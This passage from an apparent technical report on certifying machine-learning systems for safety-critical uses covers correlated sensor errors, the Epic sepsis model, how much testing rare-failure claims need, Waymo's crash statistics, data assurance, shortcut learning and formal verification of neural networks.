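The risk from a detector that finds 98 percent of drones could fall anywhere between the two results in the bottom row. It just meets the limit if all the misses are away from the landing path, but exceeds it sixteenfold if they are all on the path, perhaps because the detector has trouble with drones seen against bright sky. The analyst therefore has to multiply error by harm within each scenario before adding up the results. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average chance of a collision gives the right answer only if the errors are uncorrelated with the danger.

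### Adding a second sensor

An obvious way to improve the example system is to add a radar. Suppose the radar misses 10 percent of drones, five times the camera's rate, and the system raises an alarm if either sensor reports a drone. If the two sensors fail independently, the system misses 2 percent × 10 percent = 0.2 percent of drones. The collision rate falls to one in 25,000 years, which is comfortably within the limit.

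Now suppose that in 1 percent of cases fog and drizzle arrive before the visibility meter detects them, so the camera cannot see the drone and the radar loses it among echoes from the rain. Each sensor's overall miss rate is unchanged, but the two now miss the same drone in about 1.1 percent of cases, 1 percent because of the weather and about 0.1 percent because of separate failures. The collision rate is then roughly one in 4,600 years, more than twice the limit. A better radar would barely help, because both sensors would still miss the 1 percent of drones lost in the fog and drizzle.

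Research on self-driving cars has found several such causes. Strong light can simultaneously overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that this significantly increased safety violations. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. The paper concludes that engineers can reduce shared influences of this kind by using sensors that work on different principles, but cannot eliminate them. The cause may also lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen frames and delays that corrupt data before the system combines it, and calibration errors that shift positions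 while every sensor still appears to work normally.

A second model, like a second sensor, may not fail independently of the first. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this problem in a 1986 experiment on separately written versions of the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 24 of the versions failed at least occasionally, and that they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few types of fault accounted for most of the shared failures. Later work showed that several versions can still be more reliable than one, so the benefit should be measured rather than calculated by multiplying the failure rates.

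Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. An airport that bought a second image model, trained on much the same drone pictures, should expect it to miss many of the same drones as the first. Before giving credit for a backup, the certifier should ask for tests in which both channels watch the same objects at the same time, and for the number of objects that both missed.

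### The Epic sepsis model

A tool that predicts sepsis in hospital patients is a well-documented case of a published accuracy figure that did not hold in practice. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis.

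Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76 to 83 percent for the model. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50 percent. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 63 percent. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12 percent of its alerts were right, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

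Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh's team discarded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

A later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how the tool's accuracy varied with the timing of its predictions. The AUC was 87 percent over the whole hospital stay, 62 percent before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Even a correct alert is unlikely to prevent harm if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

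These results are for the original model, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 82 to 92 percent, against 65 to 84 percent for the original, and this time it was consistent with Epic's own figures. It was only slightly lower when they excluded scores from after clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

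Because sepsis was uncommon, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had it when the alert threshold was set to catch 60 percent of cases. The threshold needed to catch that share varied from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get a very different balance of misses and false alarms.

The measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits and got AUCs of 85, 89 and 94 percent. The definition with the highest AUC was the narrowest, covering 1.2 percent of visits. At a threshold that balanced false alarms and missed cases, 6.8 percent of flagged patients had sepsis by that definition, compared with 11.4 percent under the definition with an AUC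 of 89 percent, which covered 2.9 percent of visits. A buyer who chose the higher of these two AUCs would have chosen the result with more false alarms per real case.

Finally, the result depends on what the evaluator counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 86 percent when they judged each hospital stay by its highest score, and 62 percent when they judged predictions hour by hour. The hourly method also raised the number of false alerts per true alert from 6 to 24. For patients who developed sepsis, the stay-level method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, but a clinician does not know when those eight hours begin. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local tuning, and Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap, so 62 percent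 may be unusually low. None of these three evaluations of the second version measured whether the alerts saved lives, so none can be used to estimate the harm term in the risk formula.

### Harms without a common scale

To add up different harms, someone has to choose an exchange rate between them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a drone collision kills 100 people, that the authority values preventing a death at $10 million, and that each runway closure costs $20,000. Detecting a drone that nobody else would have seen is then worth $1 million, because it avoids a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss. The detector finds 19.6 drones a year, worth $19.6 million, and its roughly 520 alarms cost $10.4 million. If the authority uses $5 million per death instead, the benefit of the same detector falls to $9.8 million, which is less than its alarms cost.

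Severity weights are value judgements, and critics can fairly object that they look like measurements. Accuracy also involves a value judgement, because it gives every error the same weight, which hardly anyone would choose on purpose. When the weights are written down, people can see them and argue about them, and the analyst can repeat the calculation with other values to find out whether the decision changes.

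Even if people agreed on how much weight to give each harm, they would still have to decide who should bear it. Tuttle and colleagues used one alert threshold for all patients. Among those under 34, the model caught only 35 percent of sepsis cases but raised very few false alarms. That 35 percent is a rough estimate because the group had only 54 cases. Among those over 69, the model caught 67 percent of cases but wrongly flagged about a third of the patients who did not develop sepsis. A lower threshold for younger patients would catch more of their cases but give their nurses more false alerts, and no formula can determine whether that is fair.

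In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) face the same choice in their work on drone detection at Sandia, where a miss is a security threat and false alarms wear down operators' trust. They propose multi-objective optimisation, which keeps the goals separate and looks for settings where improving one would worsen another. This eliminates settings that are worse on every count, but someone still has to choose among the rest, and they leave open how to formalise that choice for certification.

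For high-consequence uses, it seems better to set a separate limit for the most serious harm and compare costs only among the designs that meet it. Suppose the airport could make the detector more sensitive, so that it missed 0.1 drones a year instead of 0.4 but raised 2,000 false alarms a year instead of 500. Only the more sensitive setting meets the limit of one collision in 10,000 years. The airport would then have to show that 2,000 needless closures a year are safe and affordable, or find another way to prevent the collisions.

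## How much testing is enough

Under the airport authority's limit, the illustrative detector may miss at most 0.5 percent of drones. Suppose the developer improves the model and it detects all 100 drones in a test. A detector that missed 2 percent of drones, four times the limit, would still have about a 13 percent chance of the same result. The certifier needs to know how many drones the test must include before luck stops being a plausible explanation.

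### The zero-failure bound

If a detector misses each drone with probability *p*, and one miss does not make another more likely, the chance that it finds *n* drones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester makes *n* large enough that a detector exactly at the limit would get through only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.005 this gives 598 drones. Dividing three by the limit gives roughly the same number, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the detector misses none of the 598 drones, an engineer would claim a miss rate below 0.5 percent "with 95 percent confidence". This means that a detector over the limit would have failed the test at least 95 percent of the time, not that this detector has a 95 percent probability of being good enough.

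The test is hard on good detectors too. One that missed only 0.1 percent of drones, five times better than required, would pass just over half the time. The tester can be fairer to it by allowing a miss or two in a longer test:

| Misses allowed | Drones needed | Chance of passing for a detector that misses 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | About 950 | 75% |
| 2 | About 1,260 | 87% |

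Each scenario that needs its own claim needs its own test of this length. If the authority cannot predict how many drones will fly at dusk, it needs 598 error-free results at dusk and another 598 in daylight. Successive images of one drone count as a single result because their errors are related.

The example airport gets 20 real drones a year, so waiting for 598 of them would take 30 years, or nearly 48 if the detector missed one. Staff would also have to know about every drone the detector missed. The practical alternative is for the airport to fly its own drones, which would take a month at 20 flights a day. False alarms are less dangerous than missed drones and much easier to measure, since the camera tracks more than 270 objects a day and almost all of them are harmless.

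### Failures too rare to test for

Nobody can test directly for the aviation benchmark of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The test would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or a century of flying for 10,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two ways around it. Extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults still takes too much testing. Multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs assumes that the programs fail independently, which no experiment can confirm at such low rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who starts with no opinion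 about a system, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, can give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, their maker would have to test them for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

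Exposing a bad system takes far less testing. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so a test would reach its first crash after about 330 miles on average. A fairly short independent test is therefore well worth requiring, even when passing it would prove little about very rare failures.

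### Counting what was known before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge by assigning a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then updating these probabilities with the test results. Together, the starting probabilities are called the prior. When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

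Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the safety claim. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the worst case after a faultless test is easy to describe. It puts 90 percent of the probability exactly on the goal and 10 percent just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one. For low rates, the number of faultless trials needed for 95 percent confidence is then about

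*n* = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (*p* − ε)

where *p* is the limit, ε is the engineers' goal, θ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal, and 19 is the ratio of 95 to 5. In the car example of Zhao and colleagues, the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a car 100 times safer. For the drone detector, suppose the goal is a miss rate of 0.05 percent, ten times better than the limit:

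| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Drones without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 166 |
| 50% | 273 million | About 650 |
| 10% | 476 million | About 1,140 |
| Ordinary test, no prior used | 275 million | 598 |

Strong prior evidence saves about three-quarters of the testing, while weak prior evidence adds to it. For the detector, the method starts to save work only when prior confidence exceeds about 56 percent. (The comparison is loose, because Bayesian confidence really is a probability that the system meets the limit.)

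The result then depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving it from simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a stop, which engineers can verify by established methods. They also suggest looking at how similar systems with similar verification performed. A detector with one camera and one learned model has neither source of support, so an assessor who claimed 90 percent confidence in it would be guessing. Even with good prior evidence, no amount of faultless testing supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor began with no reason to believe such a claim.

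Failures greatly increase the testing this method requires. Showing that self-driving cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers after 43 deaths takes about 79 billion miles in the 90 percent case, compared with 5 billion in RAND's calculation.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to classifiers and finds that the confidence lost after one failure also depends on how much detail the log records. If the log shows an error but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm, the assessor can recover the lost confidence with a finite number of further correct results. If the log identifies the error as a miss, recovery may take 1,000 times as many correct results, or be impossible. This is because a sceptic could believe that a good classifier of this kind makes only false alarms, so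 that a single miss proves the classifier is not a good one. The assessor can answer the sceptic with evidence, for instance from comparable classifiers, that even good ones make both kinds of error. An assessor who works from the vaguer log is too optimistic without knowing it, so the airport should record misses and false alarms separately from the start.

Both papers mostly assume that each trial is independent and has the same chance of failure. Salako and Muhammad relaxed this assumption and found that, with even a little doubt about independence, a long run without failures at first raises confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero. This is because the run might only reflect easy conditions, such as a clear, calm summer at the airport.

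### What driverless mileage now establishes

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no company had driven close to 275 million miles without a human driver in the car. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles on ordinary city streets, nearly five times the distance in the study that Britain's Department for Transport cited.

The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. That is about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to be due to chance. The comparison includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

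These are the company's own calculations, though it publishes the data behind them. IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, made an independent check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and discarded those that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. IIHS could not make this comparison for other companies because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles.

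Waymo's 271 million miles do not settle the question for deaths, though they are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. That figure assumes no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million miles. It also comes from a national average that includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately. If all three or so of its most serious crashes had been fatal, the rate would have been about one death per 90 million miles, close to the national average. Waymo's much lower rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the mileage alone is not yet enough to show one.

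A total also hides differences between places. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. At the local human rate, its 67 million miles in Los Angeles would have produced about ten, so zero is impressive. Its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta would have produced about two, and a car no safer than a human driver would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none. The cities also get little or no snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it.

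Zhao and colleagues calculated how far evidence from one city carries over to another. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough to support the claim under their strong prior. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that city B is no more dangerous for the car, the maker needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, the maker needs 170 million, more than in city A. This is because the 90 percent confidence in the car's design no longer applies directly in city B, and a vaguer belief that the cities are alike replaces it. A second airport that wants to rely on the first one's trial will face the same question.

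Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few for each. The total is therefore better evidence of how the company develops and releases software than of how the release now on the road performs, so a certificate for one defined version needs further evidence.

### Testing on what the system will actually meet

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. If airport staff flew all 598 test drones at noon, a detector that found every drone in daylight and missed a fifth of them at dusk would pass every time. The test therefore has to follow the operational profile.

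Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that certification most lacks such testing. They criticise the draft of the EU's AI Act then under discussion for demanding extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They would base certification on a precisely defined domain, minimum performance figures taken from a risk analysis, and a test with independent random samples from that domain. They compare this approach with the randomised studies that measure whether a medicine works.

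Their idea of a defined domain requires more than a list of conditions: someone has to describe how to obtain one random sample at a time, clearly enough that outsiders would do it the same way. At the airport, a tester could draw a date and hour from radar and police records, a drone type from sales figures, and a starting point from a map. The tester would then fly that drone from that point at the same time of day and year, such as dusk in November.

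Nessler and colleagues also reject the idea of an official, fixed test set. Once passing it is worth money, some information about it will leak into training, perhaps only because engineers remember what kinds of pictures it contains. They want samples drawn at random after training ends. For the airport, this means new flights for each certification, which costs more than reusing the same images.

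Nessler and colleagues' argument is convincing for a limit such as 0.5 percent, where a properly random test is feasible and nothing else gives a direct answer. It is less convincing for a limit of one failure in a billion hours, where the test they call indispensable is impossible. When failures are too rare to show up in a test, a certifier needs other kinds of evidence, but they call rules about training data "at best futile", arguing that only the finished model's behaviour counts. They acknowledge that random tests also do not predict how a model will stand up to deliberate attack, and a person who wants to get a drone past the detector will look for the conditions in which it fails. All three also worked on an earlier certification scheme, which *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) limited to low-risk uses.

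Testers can sample conditions in different proportions from real use if they correct for the difference. Suppose 10 percent of drones fly at dusk, but half of the 600 test flights take place then because the developer is worried about the light. The detector misses six drones at dusk, or 2 percent, and none in daylight. Its raw miss rate is 1 percent, but weighting the dusk and daylight rates by their real shares gives 0.2 percent. The extra dusk flights also show that the detector fails a separate 0.5 percent limit for dusk. Testers could easily have overlooked that failure if they had matched the real proportions and flown only 60 flights at dusk.

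Simulation and synthetic data can reveal failures with little effort. A developer can place thousands of artificial drones against glare, cloud and flocks of gulls, then use the model's misses to choose conditions for real test flights. Successful detections are weaker evidence, because the artificial images may lack whatever causes the model to miss drones in real ones. Nessler and colleagues allow synthetic samples to replace some real ones, but only with a precise mathematical argument for the particular application. At the airport, a reasonable start would be to reproduce 100 real flights in the simulator and check that the detector misses the same drones in both.

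Simulation can also test events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because too few real miles have been driven to provide it. But the test covers only crashes that people caused, so it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only the software would cause. It is best used to support the prior confidence in a Bayesian calculation, and real-world driving is still needed afterward.

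### Fixing the plan beforehand

A 5 percent chance of passing by luck applies only to a single test whose pass rule is fixed in advance. Suppose the tester plans 598 flights with no misses, sees one miss, and decides to continue to 950, passing the detector if there are no more misses. A detector exactly at the limit now has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing at either point. If a developer submits ten versions, each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. The developer may be acting in good faith, retraining after each failure and trying again.

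Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, want developers to register their study designs in advance and to register any later updates. They illustrate the need with two invented drone defence systems. In the first example, a start-up wins a public contract with excellent results in urban and rural areas, but all its data came from fixed-wing drones, and the radar misses an attacker's rotor drone. In the second, an army requires 85 percent accuracy. The system appears to meet the requirement, but it was trained only on fine-weather data and an employee has manipulated the accuracy figure. The manufacturer withholds the study design as a trade secret, and the system fails in a hailstorm.

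Registration would help in the first case if the form required a list of the drone types to be tested. Registration alone would not stop an employee from falsifying a result. Someone other than the developer has to choose the samples, run the test and keep the records to prevent that. The airport's plan should state the software version, the number of flights, how the tester will select them and how many misses are allowed. It should also define a miss, since an alarm that sounds after the drone has crossed the runway is too late to be useful.

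### Two tests in practice

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports results from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. The trial compared two ways of reading breast X-rays: radiologists supported by AI, and the usual two radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

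The trial's best feature is its count of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Researchers who count only the cancers found at screening cannot tell how many were missed. A higher detection rate might also come partly from finding tumours that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with so many women in the trial. The trial therefore gives good evidence that screening with AI support finds more cancers, but only weak evidence that it misses fewer dangerous ones.

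The researchers tested radiologists and software together, as a clinic would use them, and compared the results with a control group. They could therefore measure whether screening improved without first settling on a tolerable rate. The study took time because they had to wait for the interval cancers to appear.

Utah began a much faster kind of test on October 5, 2026. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), an AI system from Nolla Health may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

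The zero-failure bound shows how much each stage could establish. If the physician finds no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and after 500 it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. A rate of 0.6 percent would mean 60 serious errors in 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable for skin creams, and the state has limited the possible harm by restricting the list, but it would be far too many for heart medicines.

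Rare types of patient are a bigger weakness. Doctors avoid some acne creams during pregnancy, for example. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of patients are pregnant. The first 500 patients would then include about five who are pregnant, and five correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of 45 percent. The state could send all such patients to a doctor, or keep full review for them until there are enough cases. Also, a physician who reviews a prescription judges whether the decision looks right, which is different from following the patient to see what happened.

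Releasing a system in stages makes sense when mistakes are mild, a person can catch them early and cases arrive quickly. A prescribing service might reach 500 patients in weeks. At the example airport, it would take 25 years for 500 real drones to appear, so the authority has to get most of its evidence from staged flights before it relies on the detector.

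## Checking the data, the robustness and the reasons behind the outputs

Even if the illustrative detector finds all 598 drones in a well-planned test, it may have recognised something that accompanied the drones, such as the blue sky on the test days, rather than the drones themselves. Someone may also have tampered with the training data so that the detector ignores any drone with a certain marking, which none of the test drones carried. Unlike ordinary software, a learned model has no readable code for its decisions that an assessor could check for such faults, so the assessor has to examine the data, the training and the model's internal behaviour.

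### Why requirements cannot be traced into a learned model

Makers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C. They break each requirement into smaller ones and link these to the lines of code that fulfil them. An assessor can follow the links from requirements to code to check that every requirement has been implemented, and from code to requirements to find any functions that no requirement calls for.

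A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, often millions of numbers adjusted by the training algorithm. No engineer can point to the weights that implement the requirement "report drones in front of cloud". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) identifies this missing link between requirements and code as the point where the aviation method fails. It also cites unpredictable outputs, which is less convincing for a detector that has stopped learning. An assessor can repeat any test of such a detector exactly, but has no written rule for predicting its output on an untested image.

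*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers and concludes that the specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. The National Academies committee goes further and treats the training data as the specification. On that view, the specification is incomplete if the training photographs leave out a type of drone. The assessor should therefore review the data as closely as a requirements document.

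### Learning assurance

EASA calls this kind of review learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests at each level. EASA adds a second V for the learned part, which makes a W. The developer sets requirements for the data, collects and checks the data, and trains and tests the model. After converting the model into the form that will run on the real equipment, the developer tests it again.

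The EU funded a two-year project, MLEAP, to find methods that would work in practice. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that sells a tool for verifying neural networks. They tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding mid-air collisions. EASA (2024) says the results will support its rulemaking on AI.

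The data have to cover the whole operational domain (completeness) and contain each condition as often as the developer has specified (representativeness). *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes how EASA expects developers to show this. Developers first write down the requirements, including a record of where the data came from. They then compare the data statistically with the specified distribution and check that the test data cover the whole domain.

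A representative dataset can contain too few rare cases for a model to learn from. If one drone in 1,000 near an airport has fixed wings, a representative set of 5,000 drone images would include about five of them. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues say in *MLEAP Final Report* that developers have to increase the share of such cases in the data, and should use the operational domain to justify the size of the increase.

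The MLEAP team found no tool that directly measures a data set's completeness or representativeness. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties, and no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. Every method needed an expert to interpret the result, and the methods they tried on speech data gave nothing useful. Part of the difficulty is that measuring how much of the world a data set covers requires already knowing what the world contains. An assessor who receives a completeness score should therefore ask what list of conditions the developer measured the data against and who wrote it.

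Labels need their own check. Suppose people label the detector's test images by eye and overlook 1 percent of the drones because the drones look too small. The test then counts those images as drone-free, so a detector that misses the same drones is scored as correct. Its measured miss rate could be zero while its true rate was 1 percent, twice the limit. The staged flights avoid this if each drone records its own position, because the label then doesn't depend on anyone seeing the drone.

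The developer must also keep training and test data separate. If 10,000 images come from 100 flights and the developer splits them at random, nearly identical images from one flight will end up in both sets, and the detector can pass the test by memorizing them. The developer should instead assign all the images from a flight to the same set. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a Sandia paper by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, recommends that assessors review how the developer split the data and look for bias in time and place. It also recommends retraining the model independently where possible.

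MLEAP also examined generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bounds were precise enough to support the test results for moderately sized networks, but were inconclusive for the deep networks that most image detectors use. The bounds also depend on assumptions about the quality of the data, so even a precise bound cannot make up for unrepresentative data, such as photographs taken only in summer.

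### Shortcut learning

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to let out air or fluid, for instance to treat a collapsed lung. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains among the features that have led X-ray models to learn shortcuts. Many patients with a collapsed lung in a hospital's archive already have a drain, so a model can score well by finding the tube. A model that does this will do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

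Ordinary test data seldom expose a shortcut because they usually come from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that accuracy therefore stays high throughout development but can drop sharply when the model is used where the cue it relies on is rarer or means something else.

An assessor who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue has good ways to test for it. A model may contain information about a cue, such as which hospital took the scan, without using it to decide. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends changing the cue while keeping the medical content the same, and checking whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, describes a first check that needs fewer resources. It takes cases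 where the cue is present but points to the wrong answer, and tests whether the model gives that wrong answer more often than when the cue is absent.

The same check would work for the drone detector. Suppose the developer flew all the training drones on clear days. The assessor takes 2,000 photographs of birds against blue sky and 2,000 of birds against cloud. If the detector mistakes 80 of the birds against blue sky for drones but only 10 of those against cloud, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the detector has probably learned to treat blue sky as a sign of a drone. Missing drones against cloud would be the more dangerous error, so the airport should fly some drones on cloudy days.

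The developer can then add photographs of drones against cloud, which breaks the link between drones and blue sky. But this works only for cues that somebody has thought of, and image models can also use cues that people cannot see. The National Academies committee wants practical methods to prevent models from learning such cues, or at least to detect when they have, and lists this as an open research problem.

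### Robustness tests and formal proofs

A robustness test measures how a model's performance changes when its input changes. For the detector, a tester could add artificial fog, blur or dirt to the recorded images and count how many drones the detector misses at each level. The results show roughly where performance starts to fall, which helps in setting the limits of the operational domain, but they cover only the changes the tester tried.

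Formal verification can cover every change within a stated set. For an image *x* of a drone, the developer might try to prove that

for every image *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value *i*, the model answers "drone"

If ε is 1/255, each pixel value can move up or down by one brightness step. Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 such values, and the number of possible variations has more than 1,400 digits, so no test could try them all. A verification tool instead calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network could produce. If "drone" still scores highest in the worst case, the tool has proved that no allowed change alters the answer. If the ranges are too wide to show this, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one. It may also find a counterexample, an allowed change that makes the model give the wrong answer.

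A yearly competition compares these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems involved it. The main image classifiers had at most a few million parameters, and the two vision transformers, a newer and more complicated design, had under 80,000 each.

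Making a model's behavior provable also tends to make the model less accurate. One set of problems used classifiers that their developer had trained to be easier to verify, on small images in ten categories. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, less than 1 percent of the brightness range, the design with the better provable results of the two was right on 84 percent of test images and provably stable on 66 percent. When the change could be up to 8/255, the figures for the same design were 57 and 35 percent. Both sets of results fall far short of a 0.5 percent miss rate.

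A certifier also has to trust the tool. The second-placed program settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. An AI coding assistant did most of the work of writing it, over two months. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check. Until then, a certifier should at least ask for matching verdicts from two independently written tools.

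The biggest limitation of the proofs is that they deal with simple image perturbations. The National Academies committee points out that these often cannot describe shifts such as fog, which changes the whole picture in a coordinated way, or a new camera, which changes the picture's sharpness, colours and geometry. Even when the competition included camera movement, the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a mast that sways by one centimetre moves a thousand times as far.

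In another of the competition's problem sets, a network that recognised 96 percent of German traffic signs recognised 88 percent of Belgian signs and 82 percent of Chinese ones, even though the test included only types of sign that Germany also has. People could not have predicted either drop from proofs about slightly altered German images.

To get closer to real conditions, developers can train a second network to generate the input changes and verify the two networks together. The competition includes an example with slanted handwritten digits. The proof covers only the changes the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that generated fog affects the detector as real fog does.

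Verification is most useful for networks with few inputs that each have a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition take five inputs describing the aircraft, so a property can cover a range of flight situations rather than only inputs close to a single image. Galibert and colleagues found that most of the properties engineers can verify today are local, except on some networks with few inputs. They recommend combining proofs with statistical tests and field trials. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also concluded that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

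### Tampering and deliberate attack

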